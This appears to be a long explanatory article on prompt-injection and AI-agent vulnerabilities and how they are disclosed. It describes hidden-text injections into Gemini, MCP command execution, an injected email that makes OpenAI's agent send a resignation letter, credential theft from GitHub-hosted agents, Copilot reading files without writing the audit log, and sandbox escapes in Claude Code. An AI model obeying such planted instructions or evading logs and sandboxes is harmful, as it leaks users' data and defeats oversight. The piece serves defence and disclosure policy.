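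The assumption fails when the settings are on a web page. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, let visitors add MCP commands without a password, and OX found 915 LangFlow installations open to the internet. A stranger could use a web browser to take control of someone else's server. LangFlow was designed for use on a local machine, so the server's owner may have been careless, but the owner had never chosen to trust the stranger.

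Hidden text on a web page can lead a coding assistant to edit its own MCP settings. In its reply to OX, Anthropic assumes that the user sees this edit and can refuse it. Windsurf users couldn't, because the program changed the file without first showing them the edit, then ran the new command. Cursor, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI all needed the user to do something first. VentureBeat objects that clicking "approve" isn't informed consent if the screen shows a change to a settings file without explaining that a program will run. That is a good objection to a badly designed screen, but it doesn't apply to an assistant that shows the full command and what it will do.

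In the Gemini case, the user hardly chose to trust anything, because Gemini would read the invitation even if the victim hadn't accepted it, according to notes Markopoulos published under the name vict0ni. Google is right that the calendar attack ends in social engineering, because the victim still has to believe the false organiser or follow the false link. But people can check an ordinary scam email for signs that something is wrong. Here the invitation looks clean, and the false information comes from Google's own assistant, which the user has good reason to trust.

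#### Legitimate uses

Invisible characters have a proper use. *Ascii Smuggling*, part of the documentation for garak, a tool that tests language models for weaknesses, explains that they can follow an emoji to select a version of it, such as a particular flag. Google could keep them there and remove them everywhere else, though the emoji technique of January 2026 suggests that a filter would also have to check what comes after an emoji. Even if Google removed them all, the main drawback would be that Gemini misread some flags. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude already blocked the attack, so the third premise does little to support Google's position.

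Google's better argument is that a filter wouldn't achieve much. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* describes the hidden text as white letters of size zero on a white background, which a filter for invisible characters would not stop. But the filter would take little work, and if an attacker had to switch to white text, people and software could find it more easily.

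The premise is much stronger for MCP, because people use STDIO to start all kinds of programs, including ones they have written themselves. A fixed list of permitted programs would stop many of these programs from working, and it might not stop attackers. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, already restricted the commands that users could choose, and OX got round the restriction in one step by using a permitted program to start a forbidden one. OX presents this bypass as a reason to change the protocol, but the bypass also supports the opposing view that a restriction in MCP would just move the attack into the program that MCP starts.

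OX also made the less drastic proposal that the libraries refuse arbitrary commands unless the developer sets an option whose name makes the danger obvious. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told TechTalks that this would keep MCP's usefulness. Existing applications would break until their developers added the option, but that is a small change. The option wouldn't protect users of a product like GPT Researcher if its developer simply turned it on, but it would make the developer stop and think, and a reviewer could search the code for it. The third premise, though a good reason to reject a fixed list, is a poor reason to reject this option.

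#### Who is better placed to act

An MCP library receives a command as text and can't determine whether it came from the developer's own file or a stranger's web browser, but the application's developer can. This is the best reason to make developers responsible, and SecurityWeek accepts it as fair. Some developers have met that responsibility. OX submitted a harmless test package to 11 directories of MCP tools, and GitHub's rejected it. Nine others published it without a security review.

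Someone well placed to prevent an attack won't necessarily prevent it, which weakens the premise. OX Security made more than 30 disclosures to separate projects. Because it searched for vulnerable products, the disclosures can't show what share of developers made the mistake, but they do show that it was easy to make. The most telling example is Flowise, whose developers knew about the danger and tried to guard against it but still failed. Repairs also took time. OX reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January 2026 and didn't get a direct acknowledgement until 18 March, more than nine weeks later.

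Companies can also pass responsibility down a chain. Anthropic leaves the checking to those who use its libraries. LangChain builds on those libraries and leaves the checking to application developers. Makers of coding assistants expect users to decide which projects they trust. Each of these positions has some merit, but the person at the end of the chain may be a customer of a company that runs one of these applications, who has never heard of MCP. OX makes this point, objecting that "shifting responsibility to implementers does not transfer the risk".

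However, OX overstates the benefit of changing the protocol when it claims that one change would instantly protect every project that depends on it. Developers would first have to install the new library, and even that may not be enough. On 20 October 2026, the MCP project published five advisories about other flaws in its TypeScript library, one of which could send one client's responses to another. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) explains that three of the five required developers to change their own code or settings as well as update. None of the five affected purely local STDIO servers.

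The project's large revision of 28 July 2026 made a modern login standard compulsory and removed some older risks, but also placed more responsibility on developers, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), which cites research by Akamai. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) describes the revision as a shift of enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines they run. Guidance for the protocol that Anthropic created now recommends that application makers take precautions with local programs, such as running them in a sandbox with few privileges, and requires them to show the user the exact command for one-click installation.

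For Gemini, the fourth premise counts against Google. Google makes the assistant, the email service and the calendar, so no other developer in between could remove the hidden characters. Users can't see the characters. A company that uses Gemini could turn off the assistant's access to email, as Snider suggested, but it would then lose the feature.

Anthropic's position is much stronger than Google's. Anthropic can justify letting MCP start any program, because that is what STDIO is for, but it has a weaker case for making this the default without an explicit warning in the code. Google declined to add a filter that three competitors seem to have added without much trouble.

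### Why nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection

Google could filter out invisible characters, and the MCP project could add an option to its libraries, but prompt injection in general has no comparable fix. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why by comparing it with database injection, the attack on the shoe shop's search box.

The shop could fix its search box because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such division and receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's review as one series of tokens. Developers can mark the review as data or train the model to ignore orders inside it, but the model still has to process the review to summarise it, and the review's text affects its output. David C therefore expects, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be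 worse)*, that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent database injection. The article tells security teams and "those owning the risk" that prompt injection will remain a residual risk.

Blocking known attack phrases doesn't solve this problem, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely.

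OpenAI tries to find the rewordings before attackers do. It trained a model to attack the Atlas agent using reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The attacking model writes a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacking model then revises the instruction and tries again several times before finalizing it. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked and adjusts the safeguards around it.

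One of these attacks used an email planted in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead. After an update, the agent detected the attack and warned the user.

OpenAI has an advantage here because outsiders can't see the agent's private reasoning. Its attacker found strategies that human testers had not found and outsiders had not reported. This suggests that the method searches well, but also that human testers had been missing a good deal. OpenAI says that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult.

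An OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. Without a success rate, it is hard to tell how much safer the agent has become, and users don't know how much risk they are taking.

### What a 1% success rate means

Even a published rate would be easy to misread, because an attacker can try many times. Suppose a hidden instruction works in 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, if an attack works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

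| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 65% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A mitigation that cuts an attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1% helps, because the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. But sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing, and an attacker who can do it unnoticed has about the same chance of success as they had with 100 emails before the mitigation.

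Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 100 people who use the same assistant. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the attacker has a 63% chance of catching at least one person, and a successful attack usually catches only one or two. Suppose instead that 1% of such emails work on everyone and the rest work on no one. The attacker then has only a 1% chance of catching anyone, but if the email works, all 100 people are victims. Both cases average one victim per 100 people, so a published rate of 1% could describe either.

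Attackers can also learn from a failed attempt and change the wording, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to work than the first. OpenAI's automated attacker improves in this way. A test that tries a fixed set of attacks once each can therefore make the product look safer than it is.

David C recommends that companies log what their systems do and look for failed attempts to use tools, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right. If an attacker plans 100 attempts and staff notice and block them after the tenth, the other 90 never happen. This works only if the attempts pass through a system that somebody is watching. An attacker who practises on their own account or their own copy of a product may not need many tries against the victim.

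Companies can't stop every attack from succeeding, so David C advises them to limit what a successful attack can do, using ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, the shoe shop's assistant couldn't look up Marta's address while reading a stranger's review, even if the review contained instructions to do so.

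The rule is harder to apply to an email assistant. If a stranger writes to ask when Ines is free, the assistant can't answer without looking at her calendar, which the stranger isn't allowed to see. The company could make Ines approve each reply, which would be safer but slower, and she might stop reading them carefully after the first fifty. Or it could let the assistant answer by itself and accept that some strangers will learn more than they should. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

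## Public advisories and CVE identifiers

Customers can decide how much risk to accept only if they know about it. Usually only the company, the platform and the researcher see the label on a closed report, so it doesn't inform customers. Any public notice is a security advisory, often with a CVE identifier.

### What a user can do with an advisory

Suppose the company publishes an advisory for the flaw Ines reported on 20 April, the same day it releases version 3.7 of its coding assistant, which fixes the flaw. According to the advisory, text hidden in a project file can make versions 3.0 to 3.6 run a command. A games studio with 40 programmers uses the assistant and has never heard of Ines.

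The studio's vulnerability scanner compares the software on each machine with public lists of known flaws. It finds that 34 machines have updated themselves to 3.7 and six still run 3.5 because someone turned off automatic updates. The security team has 300 other alerts that week, but according to the advisory, one file from a stranger is enough for an attack, so the team updates those six machines first. Version 3.0 came out in January, and any of the 40 programmers could have opened a hostile project since then, so the team also searches its logs for commands that nobody remembers running and replaces the passwords stored on two machines.

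The 34 machines would have got the fix without an advisory, but nobody would have known to update the other six quickly, and nobody would have searched the logs.

A scanner can miss vulnerable software if the record it reads is incomplete. OSV's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) describes the flaw in its text as affecting every version before 2.1.2, but its list of affected versions includes only five, starting with 2.0.73. A scanner that used only the list would not flag a machine running 2.0.60. A CVE identifier also isn't enough for a team to decide what to fix first. According to notes from the CVE Program (2026), Ray Carney of the security company Tenable made this point at a forum in July 2026 and said that teams also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw and can reach it on their systems.

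### Who may assign an identifier

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, pays for the CVE Program, and the non-profit MITRE runs it. Most identifiers come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which include software companies, research firms and bounty platforms. There were 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). A software company usually assigns identifiers only for its own products. Organisations called Roots supervise groups of CNAs, and a "CNA of last resort" can assign identifiers for products that no other CNA covers.

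The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, distinguish between what a CNA must do and what it should do, which is only a recommendation. A CNA should assign an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope that is public or soon will be. It should also disclose a vulnerability that could do significant harm, or that requires other people to act or to assess their own risk. A company can decline to do either without breaking the rules.

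Other duties are firmer. A CNA must publish the record within 72 hours of announcing an identifier. A software company that is a CNA must also have a public page for advisories or similar notices that requires no login. A CNA may not decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and the rules name cloud services and AI as examples. The rules also provide a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, so these products can have CVE records.

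A flaw can get an identifier before a fix exists. The record should list fixed versions if there are any, but the identifier alone shows only that a CNA considers the flaw real.

These rules are hard to apply to prompt injection. Bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique doesn't normally count as a vulnerability, and a filter that catches most hidden instructions seems to be such a technique. But if the attack also sends a customer's files to a stranger, it harms confidentiality, which is covered by the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that assigning a CVE identifier to an individual model is usually a mistake, because the real vulnerabilities are in the applications and frameworks around it. The program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record a similar view in a discussion of a draft playbook meant to clarify when flaws in AI systems should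 get identifiers.

Another rule is relevant to the dispute over the Model Context Protocol. If a specification can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier; otherwise, they all share one. The protocol's local connections can be used safely if the developer writes the command, so the rule supports the separate identifiers that OX Security listed for products that let strangers choose it.

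### OpenAI's policy of November 2025

OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority for its own products and services. Under its policy of 20 November 2025, it will generally assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users have to act on, and will generally not reserve them for server-side issues. In either case, the flaw has to be exploitable and important. OpenAI does not assign identifiers for misconfigurations, informational findings or defence-in-depth fixes, which strengthen a further layer of protection. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model safety problems, which OpenAI wants people to report through other channels.

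OpenAI often reserves a CVE identifier for a qualifying flaw soon after confirming it, and shares the identifier with the researcher. The identifier stays private until disclosure, when OpenAI lists it on a public page and credits the researcher on request. OpenAI asks researchers to keep the details private until it has a solution or a "sufficient mitigation", so an advisory could describe a flaw that OpenAI has only made harder to exploit.

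The policy covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. OpenAI therefore commits to issuing a CVE identifier for a flaw that an outsider reports, but not if an employee had already found it, even though the risk to users is the same.

Excluding informational findings also means that whether a vulnerability gets an identifier depends on triage. PromptArmor's report about the log viewer was accurate, but it was marked Not Applicable for seven weeks. Even if OpenAI had distributed the viewer as software, a report with that label would probably not have led to an identifier.

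#### Flaws in hosted services

One sensible reason to exclude server-side flaws is that users of a hosted service have nothing to install. The games studio's scanner would find no ChatGPT version to check. Notices also take time to read. If 500 hosted services each published 20 notices a year, a team that followed them all would receive 10,000, most of which would require no action.

But if a hosted assistant had been leaking files for three months, repairing it wouldn't undo the leak. The studio might still have to replace passwords, search its logs and warn its own customers, and it would need to know about the leak to do any of that.

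Writing privately to the customers whose data had leaked would be better than a public notice, if OpenAI could identify them. In the log viewer's case, the data left when a developer's browser requested an image from the attacker's server, so OpenAI's servers may have had no record of the request. If a company can't tell who lost data, a public notice is the only way to reach everyone who might have.

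The better test for publishing is whether customers still have anything to do, including checking whether the flaw affected them before it was fixed. The CVE Program's recommendation comes close to this because it covers flaws that require "risk assessment" by others, as well as those that require action. OpenAI's policy allows for such cases with the word "generally", but doesn't specify what would justify an exception.

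### Microsoft's two decisions about Copilot

In June 2024, Microsoft said it would publish CVE identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. In 2025, it applied this policy to two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office documents and email.

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found the first and named it EchoLeak. An attacker could email hidden instructions to someone who used Copilot. When that person later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the instructions could make Copilot leak data from their files and messages, without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers, rated it Critical and published CVE-2025-32711 in June 2025. It said that customers didn't need to do anything and that the flaw hadn't affected any of them.

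Zack Korman, chief technology officer at the security firm Pistachio, reported the second flaw in July. Copilot is supposed to record in the customer's audit log when it reads a file for someone, but Korman found that it could summarise a file without doing so. An employee about to join a competitor could have gone through confidential documents this way.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in August without a CVE identifier. According to Korman, it first said that identifiers were for fixes that required customers to act. When he pointed to the 2024 policy, Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw Important, one step below Critical, so the policy didn't apply. It also told him it had no plans to notify customers.

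Customers affected by the audit-log flaw had more left to do than those affected by EchoLeak, though it makes sense to rank EchoLeak as more severe. EchoLeak let a stranger steal data, while the audit-log flaw only hid what someone had read. But fixing that flaw could not restore the missing log entries, and some customers had probably relied on those logs. For example, a hospital that had cleared an employee of snooping in July because the log was empty would have wanted to reopen the case.

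Microsoft could correctly answer that severity is easier to judge consistently than how each customer uses a log. But a missing entry in an audit log is an unusually clear case, because customers keep these logs to check what happened earlier.

### The "Comment and Control" reports

GitHub Actions is a service that runs automated jobs on software projects, such as testing each proposed change. Several companies offer AI agents that work inside it. Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University found that a prompt injection in text submitted by a stranger, such as a comment or the title of a proposed change, could make these agents reveal a project's passwords and access keys.

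Guan published *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* in April 2026, after three companies had paid for the reports. None of the three had published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier.

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot Agent |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Company's position | The tool is not designed to resist prompt injection | Accepted the report | First a known issue, later an architectural limitation |
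| Known change | Blocked one command; updated the documentation | Added instructions to the agent's system prompt | None announced; looking for ways to restrict access |

Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could steal more sensitive data, such as access keys. Guan showed that it could. In November, Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. That is a small reward for a flaw rated critical. Under its May 2026 bounty policy, Anthropic pays the same sum for reports that lead it to document a risk, so it may have seen this flaw mainly as a risk to warn users about.

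Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that the documentation now says the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted changes. The documentation also recommends that a project's maintainers approve each outside contribution before the tool runs.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first closed the report as Informative. It called the problem "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk" and said it had been unable to reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code, which contained a filter meant to keep credentials away from the commands the agent runs. The attack had defeated this deliberate protection. GitHub reopened the report and paid in March 2026, thanking Guan for having "sparked some great internal discussions".

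Guan says GitHub then marked the report Resolved, which on HackerOne is supposed to mean that the flaw no longer works. But in its closing message, GitHub described the exposure as a known consequence of the current design and said that staff were still exploring ways to restrict it.

#### Would an advisory have helped?

None of the three companies answered Lyons's questions, so they haven't explained publicly why they published no advisories. The hosted-service argument could cover Copilot Agent, which runs on GitHub's own infrastructure, but not the other two, because projects choose which version of those to run and can stay on an old one. Guan told Lyons that some users were running old versions and might never learn that they were vulnerable.

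A better defence is that the danger depends on a project's settings. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from jobs triggered by outsiders' changes, though some projects choose to allow access. Under the CVE rules, the result generally shouldn't count as a vulnerability if an authorised user changed a safer default and the change was well documented. But this defence holds only if the documentation is clear when people choose their settings. Anthropic updated its warning after Guan's report, and someone who had set up the tool the previous summer had no particular reason to reread the page.

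The companies' fixes were also only partial. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports Guan's view that Google's new instructions left the agent with the same powers, and that the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with a different command. He didn't try a full bypass after Anthropic's change. If he is right, an advisory listing the changed version as fixed could have done harm, because scanners would have stopped warning people who were still exposed.

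The companies could have avoided this by listing every version as affected and describing the safe settings. The CVE rules don't require a fix, and a warning sent through scanners would have reached existing users who never reread the documentation. The lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents may explain some of the companies' hesitation, as The Next Web suggests, but Microsoft had already published a CVE identifier for EchoLeak, which was also a prompt injection.

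### An identifier for the library but not for Claude Code

The earlier of the two network-filter flaws in Claude Code's sandbox did get an identifier, CVE-2025-66479. The flaw turned "allow nothing" into "allow everything". Anthropic fixed it in sandbox-runtime, the library that contained it, on 24 November 2025 and in Claude Code two days later. Claude Code's release notes mentioned a correction to how its proxy looked up network addresses but didn't describe it as a security fix. The CVE record, published on 2 December, named only the library and gave a severity of 1.8 out of 10.

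According to Guan's own timeline, a GitHub user called bendrucker publicly raised the flaw with the library's developers three days before Guan reported it through HackerOne on 21 November. Guan describes his discovery as independent. Accounts differ on who found the flaw, and some credit Guan.

Guan asked for a separate identifier for Claude Code, and Anthropic replied that the root cause was in the library. The current CVE rules support Anthropic, because they bar a CNA from assigning more than one identifier when several products are vulnerable through the same shared code. Those rules are newer than the case, but their list of changes since *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*, the version in force at the time, doesn't include this rule. Guan also compared the case to React and Next.js, two web development tools that got separate identifiers for the same flaw in December 2025. That comparison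 no longer supports Guan's request, because the Next.js record has since been rejected as a duplicate of React's.

However, under the same rules, the products share the identifier. The record could have named Claude Code as an affected product, and Anthropic could have published an advisory for Claude Code that cited the identifier. A studio whose scanner looked for "Claude Code" would then have got a warning. Guan's complaint that users heard nothing is therefore much stronger than his case for a second identifier.

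Other companies also struggle to connect a flaw in a component with the products that contain it. At the CVE Program's July forum, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said inconsistent names and incomplete data make this hard. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot on the same problem, since a product that includes a flawed component isn't always vulnerable itself.

#### Has Claude Code ever had a sandbox advisory?

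Claude Code has had an advisory for a sandbox flaw since 6 February 2026, although Guan has also claimed that it never had one. His claim may have been true when he first complained in December 2025. The flaw, CVE-2026-25725, let hostile code inside the sandbox plant a settings file that ran commands outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code started. The CVE record lists Claude Code itself and links to an advisory in Claude Code's public repository.

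A second advisory followed on 21 April. The GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes a flaw that could make Claude Code write files outside the user's working folder. It lists all versions before 2.1.64 as affected, credits an outside researcher and rates the flaw 10, the maximum severity. Version 2.1.90 was already out on 1 April, so users who updated automatically had the fix at least 20 days before attackers could read the advisory.

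Guan's claim is better supported if it is limited to the network filter, which neither advisory covers. The record for the 2025 filter flaw listed only the library. By mid-July, the library's public list had no advisory for the filter flaw he reported in April 2026.

Anthropic has also published advisories for flaws that attackers exploit through prompt injection. To exploit the flaw described in April reliably, an attacker had to get Claude Code to read untrusted text, and GitLab lists a similar condition for the sandbox flaw of July 2026. Anthropic could fix both flaws in ordinary code and name a fixed version, but it had no such complete fix for the tool in the Comment and Control attack. That difference might explain why only some of these flaws got advisories, but it can't explain why the network filter flaw, which Anthropic had fixed, didn't get one.

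### When a company decides about its own flaws

In April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who then led CISA's work on vulnerability disclosure, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program. Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). Cerkovnik has since joined Anthropic as head of vulnerability disclosure.

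A company that is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw in them should have an identifier. It also writes the description and usually chooses the severity. This arrangement has advantages, because the company's engineers know which versions contain the flaw and can have the record ready when the fix comes out. But the company also has to pay for the repair and answer to annoyed customers, so it has reasons to call a flaw minor or decide that it isn't a flaw.

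This may change less for Anthropic than it seems. GitHub assigned CVE-2026-25725, and GitHub normally acts when a project's own maintainers ask for an identifier, so Anthropic already had a lot of influence over the assignment. A company that becomes a CNA also takes on duties that help researchers, because it must publish its policy on identifiers, name a public contact and answer requests in a timely manner.

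The rules also limit the company's authority. Other CNAs should agree when a supplier says that its product has a vulnerability, but this doesn't apply when the supplier says that none exists.

The CVE Program is also testing a different role for AI companies, as CNAs for flaws that their models find in other people's software. The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* runs for an initial six months. Participants must have a person check each finding and supply evidence that others can reproduce. They may not assign an identifier if the product's supplier is a CNA. If it isn't, they have to tell the supplier that it can choose another CNA, then wait 72 hours.

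Under the pilot, any public disclosure that meets the program's criteria should get a CVE identifier, however minor the flaw. OpenAI and Microsoft set a much higher threshold for flaws on their own servers. A participant could therefore publish records for minor flaws in a volunteer's software but none for an important flaw in its own hosted service.

### Appealing a refusal

If the company is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for the product, a researcher who wants a CVE identifier has to ask the company first. If it refuses, the next step depends on whether the flaw is already public.

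| Is the flaw public? | Company's answer | Next step under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | It refuses, or doesn't answer within 72 hours | A Root decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, tells another CNA to assign an identifier |
| No | No vulnerability exists | The researcher has to open a dispute |
| No | A vulnerability exists, but it won't get an identifier | The researcher can ask a CNA of last resort, or assign one if they are a CNA with a suitable scope |

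The third row has applied since August 2026. A researcher no longer needs to open a dispute if the company admits that the flaw is real. This could make it easier to get identifiers for flaws that OpenAI confirms but considers too minor for one, although someone must still make the flaw public before a record can appear.

Suppose Ines publishes her finding at noon on a Monday and asks the company for a CVE identifier. If she has heard nothing by noon on Thursday, the Root has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it decides that it is, another CNA should assign an identifier within 72 hours of the Root learning of the refusal, so Ines could have one by Sunday.

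In practice she might wait longer, because MITRE, which runs one of the CNAs of last resort, treats a successful dispute as an ordinary request and ranks it among the others waiting. MITRE says such disputes are common when a company has a "bug bar", a level of risk below which it assigns no identifiers. OpenAI's requirement that a flaw be important is much like a bug bar.

A formal dispute also starts with the company. Under a procedure that the CVE Program (2022) has since replaced, the researcher sent reasons and evidence to the CNA, which had three business days to acknowledge them and normally five more to decide. The researcher could then appeal to the Root, then to the Root above it, and finally to a council of Roots, which could decline to hear the case. Companies can also file disputes, and a CNA can withdraw a record it has published, as VulnCheck did with its three records about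 Claude Code.

Researchers sometimes win disputes over whether a flaw is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe one such dispute between a researcher and a software company that was also a CNA. Another CNA took up the dispute and eventually published a record itself.

Other appeals look less deserving to the company. Curl's maintainer, posting as bagder, described a reporter who went to MITRE after the project refused a CVE for a flaw it didn't consider serious enough in the circumstances. Someone replied that "everyone wants a CVE on their CV". An identifier can help a researcher's career even if it is of little use to anyone else.

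Under the August 2026 rules, a company loses its right to decide first if it accepts requests for CVE identifiers only under terms that restrict what is needed to assign and publish them. The researcher may then go to another CNA. A company whose only channel is a bug bounty that forbids publication therefore loses that right.

A successful appeal produces a public record, but it doesn't require the company to fix the flaw or notify its customers, and the company can still have the record marked as disputed. MITRE also won't publish a record of a flaw whose essential details are secret, so a researcher who wants a record for a flaw in a hosted service may have to publish the details first, perhaps while the flaw can still be exploited.

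## How researchers check whether "resolved" means fixed

On HackerOne, Resolved means a flaw no longer reproduces. In practice, this may mean only that someone repeated the researcher's attack and it failed. An attack can fail for several reasons, some of which leave the flaw in place.

### What the company may have changed

Ines reported that hidden text in a project file could make an assistant run a command without asking. A complete fix would remove the cause, for example by sending every command through one permission check in ordinary code. A partial fix would remove the flaw in only some places, so the assistant might ask for permission in its desktop app but not inside a code editor. A mitigation, such as training the model to ignore most hidden instructions, would leave the flaw in place. The company could also block only the sentence Ines hid in her test file, which would stop her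 demonstration but almost no other attacks.

Ines's original test would probably fail after any of these changes, so she can't tell which change the company made by repeating only that test.

A change can also fully fix one problem but only mitigate another. A permission check, for example, only mitigates prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its description of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which Willison (2026) quotes. The mode restricts the network requests that an attacker could use to get data out, but it doesn't keep hidden instructions out of what ChatGPT reads, and those instructions could still make an answer wrong.

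There is some evidence on how often a change stops the demonstration of a flaw without properly repairing it. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study in which AI agents tried to repair 112 real security bugs from 84 open-source projects. The newest model tested stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but its patches passed the tests that the projects' developers had written for the real fix only about 61% of the time. One poor patch for the programming language PHP stopped the crash by rejecting any input that looked unusual, which also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle.

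AI wrote these patches for ordinary code, so the rate may be quite different for fixes that a company's engineers write and review. The developers' tests also failed at least one correct patch, because the agent had added a test that clashed with theirs. The researchers call a patch that only stops the crash "strictly worse than no fix at all", since it makes people think the problem is solved. This claim goes a little too far when the flaw's details are public, because blocking the published attack at least stops people from copying it.

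### Repeating the attack and changing it

The researcher should first repeat the original test as exactly as possible. If the attack still works, the flaw isn't fixed, at least for that tester, whatever the company says.

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) describes a flaw that let a link open ChatGPT and automatically submit an attacker's prompt. Tenable reported it on 15 April 2025. OpenAI released a fix to 1% of users on 22 April and told Tenable on 30 April that everyone had it. On 6 May, Tenable found that the flaw was still there. OpenAI asked for ideas, and on 11 July it replied that it had improved its link filter and added protection against automatic submission. The advisory lists these changes as the solution but doesn't record a test of them.

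The release to 1% of users shows why a single tester can be misled about a hosted service. Between 22 and 30 April, two people could have run the same test on the same day and got different results, and neither could have looked up which version of ChatGPT they were using, as they could have with installed software.

A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the researcher may have made a mistake in the test. With installed software, the researcher can run the same test on the old version. If the attack works there but fails on the new version, the update probably stopped it. If it fails on both, the test may be broken, or something outside the program may have changed. Outside changes are easy to make in AI products, because an assistant installed on a laptop often relies on a model on the company's servers, which the company can change without releasing a new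 version of the assistant. With a hosted service, the researcher usually has no old version to test.

Researchers next try close variants of the attack, such as different wording, a web page instead of a file, or the phone app instead of the website. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to the web addresses it opened, because attackers had used this to steal information. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes a variant that leaked data even though ChatGPT opened every address exactly as the attacker had written it. Radware reported the variant on 26 September 2025, Bugcrowd reproduced it within four days, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. OpenAI's earlier change had worked as intended, so anyone who repeated only the older attack would have thought the leak was closed.

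Researchers also need to test different versions of a product separately. When OpenAI first added its link filter to ChatGPT in 2023, the researcher Johann Rehberger found that the website still loaded some images from arbitrary addresses and that the iPhone app remained exposed (Collins, *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw*).

Variants can also reveal that a company has fixed only one instance of a wider mistake. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reports about Claude Code, received between mid-2025 and January 2026. In each, an attacker's code could run before the user had said whether they trusted the project. The attacks used different inputs, but each fix applied the same rule, which was to ignore the project's settings until the user agreed. After the first fix, a tester who tried everything else that Claude Code read at startup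 might have found the other two flaws.

If a variant of the reported attack works, either the fix is incomplete or the researcher has found a separate flaw. The researcher can be more confident in the fix if every variant they try fails, but an attacker may still think of one that works.

### Versions, release notes and the company's explanation

For installed software, the researcher can compare the release notes of the old and new versions. Anthropic, for example, publishes notes for Claude's desktop app by version and date. A note that describes the flaw is good evidence that the company tried to repair it. If the notes don't mention the flaw, the researcher learns little, because the company may have fixed it without announcing it.

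If the code is public, the researcher's best check is to compare the versions before and after the fix. This shows whether the change removes the cause or only blocks one input, and the researcher can then search for the same mistake elsewhere. But public code for an installed program doesn't show what the company's servers do. Outsiders usually can't inspect a hosted service's code, and any release notes describe only the changes the company chose to mention.

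Users also need to know which version first included the fix. Suppose version 3.0 is vulnerable, version 3.16 is not, and nobody has tested the 15 releases between them. Ines can test 3.8 first, then keep halving the remaining range, and find the first fixed version in four rounds. This works only if no later release undid the fix, and if the attack is unreliable, she has to try it many times in each round. Even after a careful search, people can disagree about the answer. Anthropic and Guan, for example, named different versions of Claude Code as the first with the sandbox fix.

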